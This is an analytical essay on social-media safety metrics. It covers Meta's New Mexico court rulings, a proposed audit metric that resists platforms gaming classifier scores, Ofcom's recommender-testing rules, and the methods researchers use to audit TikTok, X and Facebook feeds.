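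There is some evidence for Béjar's alternative. In an early version of the project with Yale, Facebook replaced the word "Report" with "This post is a problem", asked young teenagers how they felt and suggested messages they could send. In the more serious cases, 43% of those who completed the new process contacted a trusted adult, compared with 19% under the old one. They also blocked people less often, although they were no more satisfied with the process. The researchers regarded this as progress, but they did not measure whether the bullying stopped, and blocking might have been the better choice for some of these teenagers.

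Meta's lawyers argued in court that the company was continuously improving safety without infringing on free speech or censoring users, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. This is a reasonable objection to measuring success by bad experiences alone, because a company that tried to remove everything that upset anyone would also remove much legitimate argument. But it does not apply to Béjar's criticism, since he had not asked for broader removal.

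The internal guide to TRIPS offers a better defence. It presents the difference between the two measures as deliberate, because prevalence reflects how well Meta enforces its rules, while surveys record what people believe they have seen. On this view, the gap is not evidence that either figure is wrong. But a parent who read only the enforcement reports could not have known that the gap existed.

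### The verdict in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. MLex reported that the state argued Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research, much of which it had kept secret. On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

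To count the violations, jurors decided how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms but would have stayed away if properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict therefore concerned what Meta told young people about its platforms, and did not establish that Meta had miscalculated or manipulated its prevalence figures.

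In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million.

The judge found that Meta's enforcement reports were not enough to inform the public about the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations (finding 62). The judge also found that the reports were hard to reach (finding 63). Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of the website that contained them, app users had to go through several menus, and nobody saw a link when signing up.

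Finding 64 relies on expert witness Nathaniel Lubin's testimony that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" instead of how common those problems actually are. This is a fair description of the proactive rate and the number of posts removed, but a less fair one of prevalence, which can also count posts that Meta's systems missed. Lubin concluded that teenagers could not learn from the reports how often users encountered things like sexual exploitation. That conclusion still holds because the figures exclude private messages and average over all ages.

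### What the judge ordered Meta to measure

The judge's orders apply to users in New Mexico and last for five years. Meta must report its progress on each measure to the court and the state twice a year and must file the reports publicly.

Only one order sets a numerical target for detecting harm. Within 30 days, Meta had to report its "current rates of detection" of new child sexual abuse material, meaning images not already known to investigators. It must report these rates at least once a year and improve on the first figure by at least 5% by the end of the five years. If the 5% is relative, a rate of 40% would have to rise only to 42%.

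The New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not define the rate. If it is the share of all new abuse material that Meta detects, someone has to estimate how much Meta misses, which is very difficult for something so rare. If it is based on the number of detections, it could rise because abusers posted more.

Meta could also detect more material by lowering its classifier's threshold and sending the extra false positives to the police. The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children had testified that most of Meta's reports were already "junk tips", and that about 75% required a warrant because nobody at Meta had looked at the material. The judge largely prevented Meta from sending more false positives by requiring a person to review every report of new abuse material from the state before Meta submits it.

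Some of the other orders resemble what Béjar had asked for. Meta must give teenagers an easy way to report unwanted sexual advances, in language that works for them, and respond promptly to their reports. It must also keep its research tools available to outside researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers are qualified.

To make the enforcement reports easier to find, Meta must show a banner to adults at least once a month and to under-18s at least once a week. The banner must link to Meta's safety information, including the part of its website that contains the reports. This may lead more people to read the figures, but it won't fill the gaps in them.

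The state had also asked for an independent child safety monitor. The judge refused, partly because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure and which standards would apply. Using a comparison that Meta had introduced, he likened the company to a polluting factory. He reasoned that a monitor normally checks whether known pollutants are within set limits, but this one would also have chosen the pollutants and the limits. He may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if disputes about it become frequent.

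He also ordered no changes to the recommender system. The state's proposals were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and would probably have violated the constitutional right to free speech and Section 230, a federal law that limits platforms' liability for what their users post.

Surveys could have provided a measurable standard, such as the share of New Mexico's teenagers who had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. But none of the judge's orders requires Meta to survey its users or publish the results.

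Meta said in August that it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period will pause until the appeal is over.

In a separate New Mexico case, another judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty of $25 billion in October 2026. A jury had found that the company deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge identified 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and that Facebook had continued to make such promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Meta's lawyers objected that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied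 on them or was harmed by them. Torrez said Meta had signalled it would appeal that ruling too, which could take three or four years.

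## Can a safety metric be made resistant to gaming?

Once a court or regulator sets a target for a safety metric, the platform has a reason to improve the number in whatever way costs it least. Burnat and Davidson looked for a score that a platform could not improve without reducing the amount of harmful content people see. They found one, but it blocks only one way of gaming, and it works only if the auditor can sort posts reliably.

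It blocks a recommender system from lowering its score by showing a different version of the same content. The system often has several versions to choose from, such as one video with different thumbnails, a post and its automatic summary, or near-identical posts by different users. A classifier may give these versions very different scores. If engineers train the system to hold people's attention while keeping the average score low, it may learn to pick the low-scoring versions without anyone intending it.

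### Why scoring each version separately fails

Burnat and Davidson call each version a variant. An auditor groups the variants into semantic classes, whose members mean the same thing for the audit's purposes. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, a class contains four sentences from HateCheck, including "I hate women" and "I absolutely loathe women".

The platform's strategy is the share of recommendations it gives to each variant, written x_v for variant v. A classifier gives the variant a score m(v) between 0 and 1, and h(v) is 1 if the variant is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

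audit score M = Σ x_v × m(v)

true harm H = Σ x_v × h(v)

M is the average classifier score across the feed, and H is the share of the feed that is harmful. The platform passes if M is no higher than a published limit, which Burnat and Davidson call the audit budget.

They want the score to have two properties. Manipulation invariance means that M stays the same when the platform swaps one variant for another in the same class. Certification means that M puts a ceiling on harm whatever strategy the platform chooses:

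H ≤ γM + β

H can never exceed 1, so setting β to 1 would satisfy this formula but provide no information. The auditor therefore has to derive the two constants from published facts about the classes before the platform acts, and the resulting ceiling has to be below 100%.

An audit that simply averages the classifier's scores fails the test of manipulation invariance. Suppose that two variants in a harmful class score 0.9 and 0.1. A feed that contains only the first has an audit score of 0.9, and one that contains only the second scores 0.1, even though both feeds are entirely harmful and say the same thing. The audit fails if even one class contains two variants with different scores. This is easily true of real classifiers, since changing the spelling of an abusive sentence is often enough to change its score.

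### Giving every version the highest score in its class

The repair gives each variant the highest score that any variant in its class receives. Burnat and Davidson call this the semantic envelope. Swapping one variant for another in the same class no longer helps, because both get the same score.

They also prove that this is the mildest fix that gives the whole class one score without lowering any variant's original score, since the class score must then be at least as high as the highest original. Using the class average would penalise the platform less, but it would lower the scores of variants that were correctly classified as harmful. A platform could also lower the average, but not the maximum, by adding low-scoring variants to the class.

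To turn the repaired score into a ceiling on harm, the auditor needs to know the coverage, α, which is the lowest repaired score of any harmful class. Every harmful recommendation contributes at least α to the total. If a share H of the feed is harmful, the audit score must therefore be at least α × H, which means that

H ≤ M ÷ α

This assumes that the auditor has labelled every variant correctly. Otherwise the ceiling needs an extra term:

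H ≤ M ÷ α + Δ

Δ is the share of the feed made up of variants whose true harmfulness differs from the label the auditor gave their class. Burnat and Davidson call it the disagreement mass.

They illustrate the repair with an invented catalogue of ten items. Four are harmless, and the other six are two variants each of three harmful posts. The last column gives how much the platform gains from showing each item, which might represent watch time.

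| Item | Direct score | Repaired score | Value to platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful A, original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Harmful A, altered | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful B, original | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful B, altered | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
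| Harmful C, original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Harmful C, altered | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With direct scoring and an audit budget of 0.10, the platform's most valuable option is to fill the feed with the altered version of B. This feed passes the audit and is 100% harmful. With the repaired scores, the most valuable feed that passes consists entirely of the third harmless item. If the auditor raises the budget to 0.20, the platform mixes the fourth harmless item with a little of A, and 7.4% of the feed is harmful.

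The zero depends on the platform choosing the most valuable feed. A platform that ignored value could combine the first harmless item with 6.25% of B and still score exactly 0.10. The formula guarantees only that B's share of the feed can't exceed 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12%. This ceiling is higher than the worst possible case because it ignores the small scores of harmless posts.

These results are all synthetic. Burnat and Davidson made every harmful item more valuable than every harmless one, and every altered version more valuable than its original, so their imaginary platform shows as much harm as the audit allows. In 500 randomly generated catalogues with the same general design and a budget of 0.20, harm averaged 100% under direct scoring and 11.6% under the repair. In a catalogue they built from real HateCheck sentences with invented classifier scores, the figures were 47% and 17%.

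The mathematical checks were thorough. One was a search through 53,130 possible strategies for a small catalogue, which found no breach of the ceiling. But nobody has measured how much real platforms could gain by choosing between versions, or whether any of them do it.

### Who decides which posts are the same?

In Burnat and Davidson's scheme, the auditor publishes a protocol for forming the classes. It lists the kinds of change to consider, such as altered spellings and new captions, and the attributes that must stay the same, such as whom the post attacks and whether it makes a threat. People then judge pairs of variants, and the auditor links a pair if confidence that the two are equivalent exceeds a threshold. A class consists of all the variants that these links connect.

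Linking can go wrong when small differences add up. One annotator might judge a cruel caption equivalent to a slightly softer one, and another might judge the softer one equivalent to a friendly tease. The cruel caption and the tease would then be in the same class, although nobody had compared them. Burnat and Davidson suggest that auditors publish the longest chain in each class and its weakest link, so that readers can spot these errors.

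The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In a six-item example, raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 put the two versions of one harmful post in separate classes. The altered version was now alone in its class with a repaired score of only 0.10, so coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10. With an audit budget of 0.20, the upper bound on harm rose from 24% to 200%, so it no longer limited anything. The metric was still formally manipulation invariant, because the platform had no other variant in that class to swap in. But if the two versions did mean the same thing, the platform could keep showing the low-scoring one.

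A platform therefore has a reason to argue for a very strict definition of sameness. Burnat and Davidson briefly consider lobbying, but they imagine the platform asking for a looser definition. They correctly conclude that it gains nothing from adding links between truly equivalent posts, since this can only raise scores. But a request for a stricter definition looks like the greater danger, and a platform could easily present it as scientific caution.

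A loose definition mainly hurts users. If the auditor puts hate speech in the same class as posts that quote it to condemn it, both get the higher score, and the platform has a reason to show fewer of both. Taking the maximum also spreads the classifier's false positives. If the classifier mistakes one harmless sentence in African-American English for abuse, every paraphrase in its class also gets a high score.

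### When the classifier or the labels are wrong

The repair can't help if every version of a harmful post scores low. If the highest score in one harmful class is 0.05 and the budget is 0.20, the ceiling is 400%, which limits nothing. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting the coverage of every class, leaving the low-scoring classes out of the guarantee, and marking them as uncertified until someone improves the classifier. This is honest, but it also gives the platform a list of the harmful content it can show with the least effect on the metric.

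Label errors can push Δ above the auditor's average error rate, because the platform chooses what to show and could fill the feed with the variants that the auditor mislabelled. If annotators agree with the auditor's labels 82% of the time, Δ could therefore be higher than 18%. In theory, a single harmful post that the auditor had labelled harmless, as the reviewer did with the photo of the girl on the bus, could push it to 100%.

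Burnat and Davidson therefore require a limit on the error rate of each variant individually. In their worked example, coverage is 0.90, the budget is 0.20, and each variant's error rate is at most 18%. The ceiling on expected harm is then 40%, which is 22% plus an 18% allowance for label errors.

Even 18% is hard to achieve. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three annotators per variant and estimate that a class of 20 variants would take about an hour of annotators' time. But if all three agree with a label, a standard one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows an error rate of up to 63%. Lowering that bound to 18% would take 16 annotators who all agree, or more than five hours of annotators' time for the same class. Burnat and Davidson have not yet tried the procedure on a real audit.

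New variants are a further problem. If the platform makes them in a way the protocol already lists, such as rewording a caption, the auditor can add them to an existing class. Burnat and Davidson exclude all other new variants from their model. The auditor could give every unfamiliar post a high score until someone checked it, but this would penalise most of the feed, since most posts are new.

On a site like Pinterest, where people view tens of millions of different posts a day, software would have to decide which posts are equivalent. That software would also make mistakes, and a recommender system could learn to exploit them just as it exploited the original classifier's.

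### Secrecy, randomness and independent measurement

Burnat and Davidson assume that the platform knows everything about the audit. The opposite approach is to keep the metric secret. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) discusses secrecy, randomisation, using several metrics, and choosing the metric only after the behaviour it measures has happened.

Secrecy helps prevent adversarial Goodhart, because people can't aim at a target they don't know. Meta could clean up the searches that Japanese regulators used because its staff had worked out which searches those were. If the regulators had used a secret list of terms, deleting the scams that appeared under obvious terms would have changed their results less. A secret metric can also reveal extremal failures, since nobody has pushed it out of its normal range.

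But a company that fails a secret test can't easily find out what to fix or show that the test was unfair. Manheim points out that secrecy undermines trust, and that the law may require transparency anyway. Secrets also leak, especially if the company can adjust its feed repeatedly and see how its score changes.

An auditor can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing ten possible metrics and choosing one at random after each quarter ends. A platform that had gamed only one of them would then have a one in ten chance of benefiting. However, the platform would get its feedback later, and nobody could compare consecutive quarters unless the auditor happened to choose the same metric for both.

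With randomised checks, the metric is public but the platform doesn't know when or where the auditor will apply it. This blocks the tactic of behaving well only while someone is watching. If a platform cleans up its feed on half of all days and an auditor inspects ten days at random, the chance that all ten are clean days is about one in a thousand. The main drawback is that the auditor needs a large sample, because violations are rare. The auditor also needs access that the platform can't restrict or detect. Random selection doesn't correct mistakes in judging posts, so a post that evades the classifier will still evade it on a randomly chosen day.

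Using several metrics mainly addresses the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described, in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the metric leaves out. It can also make evasion harder. If two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful posts and their errors are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the classifiers learned from the same labels, the figure could be close to 20%.

Using more classifiers can also increase false positives. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless posts could together flag up to 2%, which is a lot when only one view in a thousand is harmful. If a platform combines its metrics into one weighted total, it can offset a bad result on one by improving whichever is easiest to improve. Setting a separate limit for each metric prevents this, but somebody has to choose the limits and decide what to do when reducing one harm increases another.

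Labellers independent of the enforcement team can count the harmful posts that its classifier misses, and Pinterest already keeps the two jobs separate. Labellers also have less reason to interpret the rules generously if their pay doesn't depend on the result.

The company has to pay for judging content twice. It must also avoid training its enforcement classifier on the labellers' decisions, even though that is an obvious way to save money. Such training would probably improve enforcement at first, but the classifier would gradually learn the labellers' blind spots, and both measurements would start to miss the same posts.

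### Classifiers that expect people to adapt

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues proposed another defence in their 2015 paper *Strategic Classification*. They treat classification as a game in which the designer first chooses a rule. People who know the rule then change their behaviour if a better result is worth the effort. The designer therefore tries to choose the rule that will work best after people have adapted to it, not the one that fits their past behaviour.

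Suppose a company wants to remove abusive posts that score 0.8 or more. It knows that people can lower a post's score by up to 0.2 by altering the spelling, and that any further changes would make the post unreadable. If the company lowers its threshold to 0.6, it will still catch these posts after people disguise them.

This blocks adversarial Goodhart by creators, but it also penalises people who weren't trying to evade anything. Someone whose harmless post scores 0.7 must now reword it or have it removed. The defence also depends on knowing how much effort evasion takes. If somebody finds a way to lower scores by 0.4 without making posts harder to read, a threshold of 0.6 is no longer low enough.

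Burnat and Davidson explain that strategic classification usually concerns people who change themselves or their posts to get past a classifier. In their model, the harmful content is fixed and the platform chooses which version the auditor's classifier sees. A lower threshold, which might stop a spammer, would not stop a platform from picking the version that scores lowest.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming" a metric before introducing it, which means imagining how people could cheat it. This takes little more than a few hours, but it can only block the tricks that someone thinks of in advance.

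### What Ofcom requires

Ofcom, which enforces the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, already has a measure on safety metrics for recommender systems in its *Draft consolidated version of U2U code*, the code for services where users share content with each other. The measure covers companies that test changes to their recommender systems on live services and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, including terrorism, hate and intimate image abuse.

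Each test should assess whether the new ranking would increase the risk of people in the UK encountering illegal content. During the test, the company should count the posts that it identified as illegal after a user complained about them. It may instead count posts that broke its own rules against the same kind of content. For each post, it should record the total number of views and the number of different users who saw it. The company should also keep a log of the results and of which version it decided to launch.

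Comparing two rankings during the same period is a sensible design. If users report one in ten illegal posts under both rankings, the totals will be far too low, but the comparison will still be right.

However, pre-gaming reveals a weakness. Suppose people see 100 illegal posts under the old ranking and complain about 20. Under the new ranking, they see 120 illegal posts but complain about only 12, because the posts are shown mostly to people who like them. The complaint count falls by 40% while the number of illegal posts seen rises by 20%. A recommender system that matches posts to tastes well could produce this result without anyone planning it.

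Burnat and Davidson's idea could help with a related problem, which is that spreading an illegal video's views across many copies can make the ranking look safer. If a user complains about one copy, the company could count the views of every equivalent copy, including those that nobody reported. This would not help if nobody reported any copy of the video.

Burnat and Davidson note that Ofcom has identified gaming as a major risk for recommender systems. But Ofcom meant users who manipulate ranking signals, not platforms that manipulate the safety metric.

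The charity Glitch has a more basic objection. Ofcom expects companies to record the risks they find and explain their decisions, but does not make clear when they have to reduce those risks. Glitch calls the result a "tick box exercise". This is a serious gap, since a company could discover that a new ranking shows people more illegal content, log this and launch the ranking anyway. One advantage of having no numerical target is that companies have less reason to game the count.

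The testing measure is final. Burnat and Davidson cite Ofcom's 2025 consultation for it, but Ofcom had already explained its decision in *Volume 2 service design and user choice*, which accompanied the first codes. Those codes came into force in March 2025, according to a government memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*. Companies may use other measures if they can show that these meet their legal duties equally well, but a company that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as complying.

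Ofcom's newer measures are not yet in force. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) announced its decisions on the 2025 proposals, including a decision that certain services should act to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. The announcement mentions no change to the testing measure. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), Ofcom submitted the draft amendments to the government the same day. They still have to go through Parliament.

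## What can an audit of a recommender system observe?

Ofcom leaves the testing of a new ranking to the company that built it. Outsiders who want to examine a recommender system must first find a way to see its feeds, which are personal, change by the hour and have no public copy. Auditors have six main ways to get evidence.

| Method | What auditors record | What they compare | What they can conclude |
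|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Posts recommended to invented users | Accounts that behave differently | How the system responds to a behaviour |
| Donated data | Histories of volunteers | Groups of users | What volunteers saw and how their use differs |
| Browser extensions | Posts on volunteers' screens, and their reactions | Randomly assigned feeds | What a changed feed does to volunteers |
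| Code inspection | Released software | The company's description and the code | Which mechanisms exist |
| Hired compliance auditors | Documents, interviews and spot checks | Company practice and legal duties | Whether required controls exist |
| Experiments run with the platform | Platform logs and survey answers | Randomly assigned rankings | What a change in ranking did at that time |

### Test accounts with identical histories

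Researchers choose every action of an automated test account, so they know exactly what a platform could have learned from it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such accounts to test whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want to see.

Researchers ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and cloned accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok while one account watched videos, then sent matching messages from new accounts that had watched nothing. In a test, TikTok recommended about as many cooking videos to four clones as to the original account, and far fewer to three fresh accounts.

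In the main experiment, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Sports betting soon made up 44.5% of one account's feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. Clones of these accounts then either skipped videos on the topic or marked them "Not Interested", which users can do only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

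In a preliminary test, both signals reduced the share of cooking videos in the feed. It was 30.5% for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and under 5% for accounts that used the button. All these accounts had the same past and the differences were too large to be likely by chance, so the accounts' latest behaviour probably explains them.

Finally, some clones began watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such a clone then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that kept rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. But any recommender system that gives people more of what they watch would produce relapses. Whether they are a fault depends on whether the user wanted protection from an old habit, which an audit with test accounts can't observe.

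An audit's findings depend heavily on which accounts it compares. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Half began with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half with searches such as "depression help". With either type of search, mental health videos made up about 45% of recommendations for accounts that lingered on them and 11–13% for accounts that avoided them. Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

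The study's claim that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations has weaker support. Every account had searched for mental health videos, so there was no baseline for how many TikTok recommends to people who never search for them. The avoiding accounts also played each video for about seven seconds while software checked whether to skip it, and TikTok may have counted this as mild interest. The labels for potentially harmful videos were not very reliable either, with an F1 score of 65% against a single human annotator.

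### Why findings about TikTok did not reproduce

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier audits, mainly Boeker and Urman's from 2022. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, and the other team's link was inaccessible.

In one audit, researchers ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website. In some pairs, both accounts went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, but only one liked videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer. In others, the accounts differed only in their apparent country.

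The earlier audits found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. In the new audit, watch time had the strongest influence, especially when an account watched a video four times. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also become more different, with a similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit.

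TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the methods could also explain part of the difference. Some of the earlier test accounts had spent less time on videos that matched their assigned interests than on other videos. And when Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request their accounts' data from TikTok, they received nearly all the viewing history but, for most accounts, none of the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only on the website. If TikTok never registered the follows, we can't use the new audit to judge how much following matters.

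The results depended on how the researchers calculated similarity. Feeds in different countries looked almost unrelated when the researchers measured the proportion of hashtags they shared. But when the researchers counted two videos as similar if they had a single hashtag in common, similarity was about 65% between accounts in different countries and 80–90% between accounts in the United States.

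A one-off audit shows only how a recommender system behaved at the time of the audit. To check whether a company has fixed a problem, auditors need to run the same audit code before and after the fix. They also need to keep the list of recommended videos so they can separate changes in the algorithm from changes in what people post.

### Donated histories

Data donation lets researchers observe real users but not control what they do. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about addiction and invited all of them to request their viewing histories from TikTok and donate them. Of these, 107 donated usable histories, which contained 4.2 million views.

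Each history lists the videos a person opened and the time each one started. Yang and colleagues estimated viewing time from the gap before the next video, and treated any gap of more than 181 seconds as a break. The 39 donors they classed as highly likely to be addicted watched an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least addicted group. They also came back every four to five hours instead of every nine.

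This comparison shows how the groups differ but not why. TikTok's recommendations may have made some people feel addicted, or people who already struggled to stop may have watched more and trained the system to keep them watching. The history contains only the feed each person got, so it doesn't show what TikTok would have recommended if that person had behaved differently.

Donors also aren't typical users. In the survey, 27% of respondents fell into the most addicted group, compared with 36% of donors, possibly because the researchers accepted only histories covering at least 90 days. Donated data are also only as complete as the company's records. Yang and colleagues checked some of their own activity against TikTok's export and found nothing missing, but Mosnar and colleagues' missing likes show that the data can be incomplete.

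### Browser extensions

A browser extension can change a feed as well as record it, as in the experiment that hid toxic posts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used an extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. Over six months, they recorded 196 million posts and comments shown to 9,386 people. One ranking moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from credible sources. A control group of 2,729 people kept the normal feeds.

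Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect was small, at 0.03 standard deviations on the study's full polarization index, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

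Feeds were assigned at random, so the new rankings are the most likely cause of the difference. The main threat to this conclusion is dropout. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, many removed it within a week or never completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed, which is reassuring but can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

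The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Creators also kept writing for the platforms' ordinary rankings. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, creators would adapt to it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit, but creators might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

### Reading X's code

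Researchers with access to a recommender system's code can read its rules directly instead of inferring them from its recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had voluntarily released. They started with the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each input back to its source. They excluded code that the current feed no longer uses.

One of their examples follows a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark to the feed of someone who does not follow that user. The code fully specifies some steps, such as the rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A ranking model, which X did not release, then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement. The basic score is

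score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The released code sets all 30 of these weights to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. Two other settings each multiply the post's score by 0.75, one because it is a reply and the other because it comes from outside the viewer's network. Together they would leave the post with 56% of its original score, unless X has changed those numbers too. Four filters can also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. All four are off by default in the released code, and X did not release Grok's instructions or definitions.

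Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that is in use depends on something X withheld. An auditor can therefore learn that X is able to reward replies more than likes, but not whether it does. The relative weight of replies and likes is the most important number in the system for anyone worried about engagement as a proxy for wellbeing.

An auditor who searches the released code without checking which files run could also easily mistake an obsolete mechanism for a current one. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with blue checkmarks by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. Those boosts no longer operate, but parts of the old system remain in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. The checkmark is now one of the ranking model's inputs, and its effect is unknown.

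Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In 2023, Elon Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Their audit is most useful to a regulator with the power to demand answers, because it identifies precise questions to ask.

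### Auditors hired under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first reports, EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok.

Platforms must let users change how their feeds are ranked. EY confirmed that Facebook and Instagram offered this option and that it was easy to find. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after someone changed the options and concluded that the choice influenced them, but did not report by how much.

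KPMG acknowledged that it could not determine whether changing the options on TikTok had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems. TikTok received a negative conclusion on this point, while the other platforms received positive ones.

This probably has more to do with the auditors than with the platforms. Their methods come from financial auditing, which checks that a control exists and works on the day of inspection. A control on a company's payments will usually still work next month, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a successful test in March is weak evidence about June. The problem KPMG described probably wasn't unique to TikTok.

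A company that can choose its auditor has little reason to pick the one most likely to admit such a problem. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors could become financially dependent on the platforms they examine. However, the researchers studied only the public versions of four audit reports, so the auditors may have done more testing than the reports describe.

*Beyond the Checkbox* recommends adding automated test accounts, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) similarly argues that such tests can check whether official audit reports are right. Two researchers worked on both *Beyond the Checkbox* and the TikTok reproduction, so they know how fragile the method can be. Still, it would suit KPMG's question well. An auditor could create pairs of cloned accounts, change the ranking option on one account in each pair, and repeat the comparison every week of the year.

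### The 2020 election experiments

A platform can randomly assign users to different rankings inside its own apps, including on phones, and link the results to its logs. The best-known example is a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some consenting users. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, from late September to late December.

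People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. Stray and colleagues point out that related experiments that removed reshared posts, political advertisements or some posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

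In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Meta had changed its usual algorithm during the study, introducing temporary emergency measures around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation, including claims of voter fraud. Using separate data on Facebook, they estimated that these measures cut misinformation in users' feeds by roughly a quarter. The control group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects users from it.

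Guess and colleagues defended their comparison, replying that it was with the algorithm in use at the time. They also noted that they had warned in their paper that the results might have been different in other circumstances.

The emergency measures did not undermine the random assignment, so the study still fairly compares a chronological feed with the ranking Meta was using that autumn, but that ranking was unusual. Compared with it, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy sources on Facebook by about 70%. As a rough estimate, if the emergency measures had reduced that share by a quarter in the control group throughout the study, without affecting the chronological feeds, the increase relative to the normal ranking would have been only about 28%. The measures covered only part of the period, so the correction should be smaller.

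The finding on polarization is harder to correct. If the normal ranking polarizes people partly by showing them misinformation, the emergency measures would have made its effect harder to detect. Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of years of earlier use.

A company that runs an experiment also controls the feed used as the comparison, so outside researchers need a full log of what it changed. This problem can arise without any deception by Meta, which had good reasons to act during a tense election. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission", though he judged the research rigorous.

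### Could a platform behave differently during an audit?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. A platform could similarly change its recommendations when it detects an audit, because test accounts are often easy to recognise. They are new, have no friends, connect through proxy servers and may scroll through hundreds of videos without a break.

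TikTok already detects some test accounts. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and another fifteen afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit was impossible. The bans were probably an ordinary defence against bots, and nothing in the study suggests that TikTok gave the accounts special feeds. But a company that can identify test accounts could also show them a cleaner feed.

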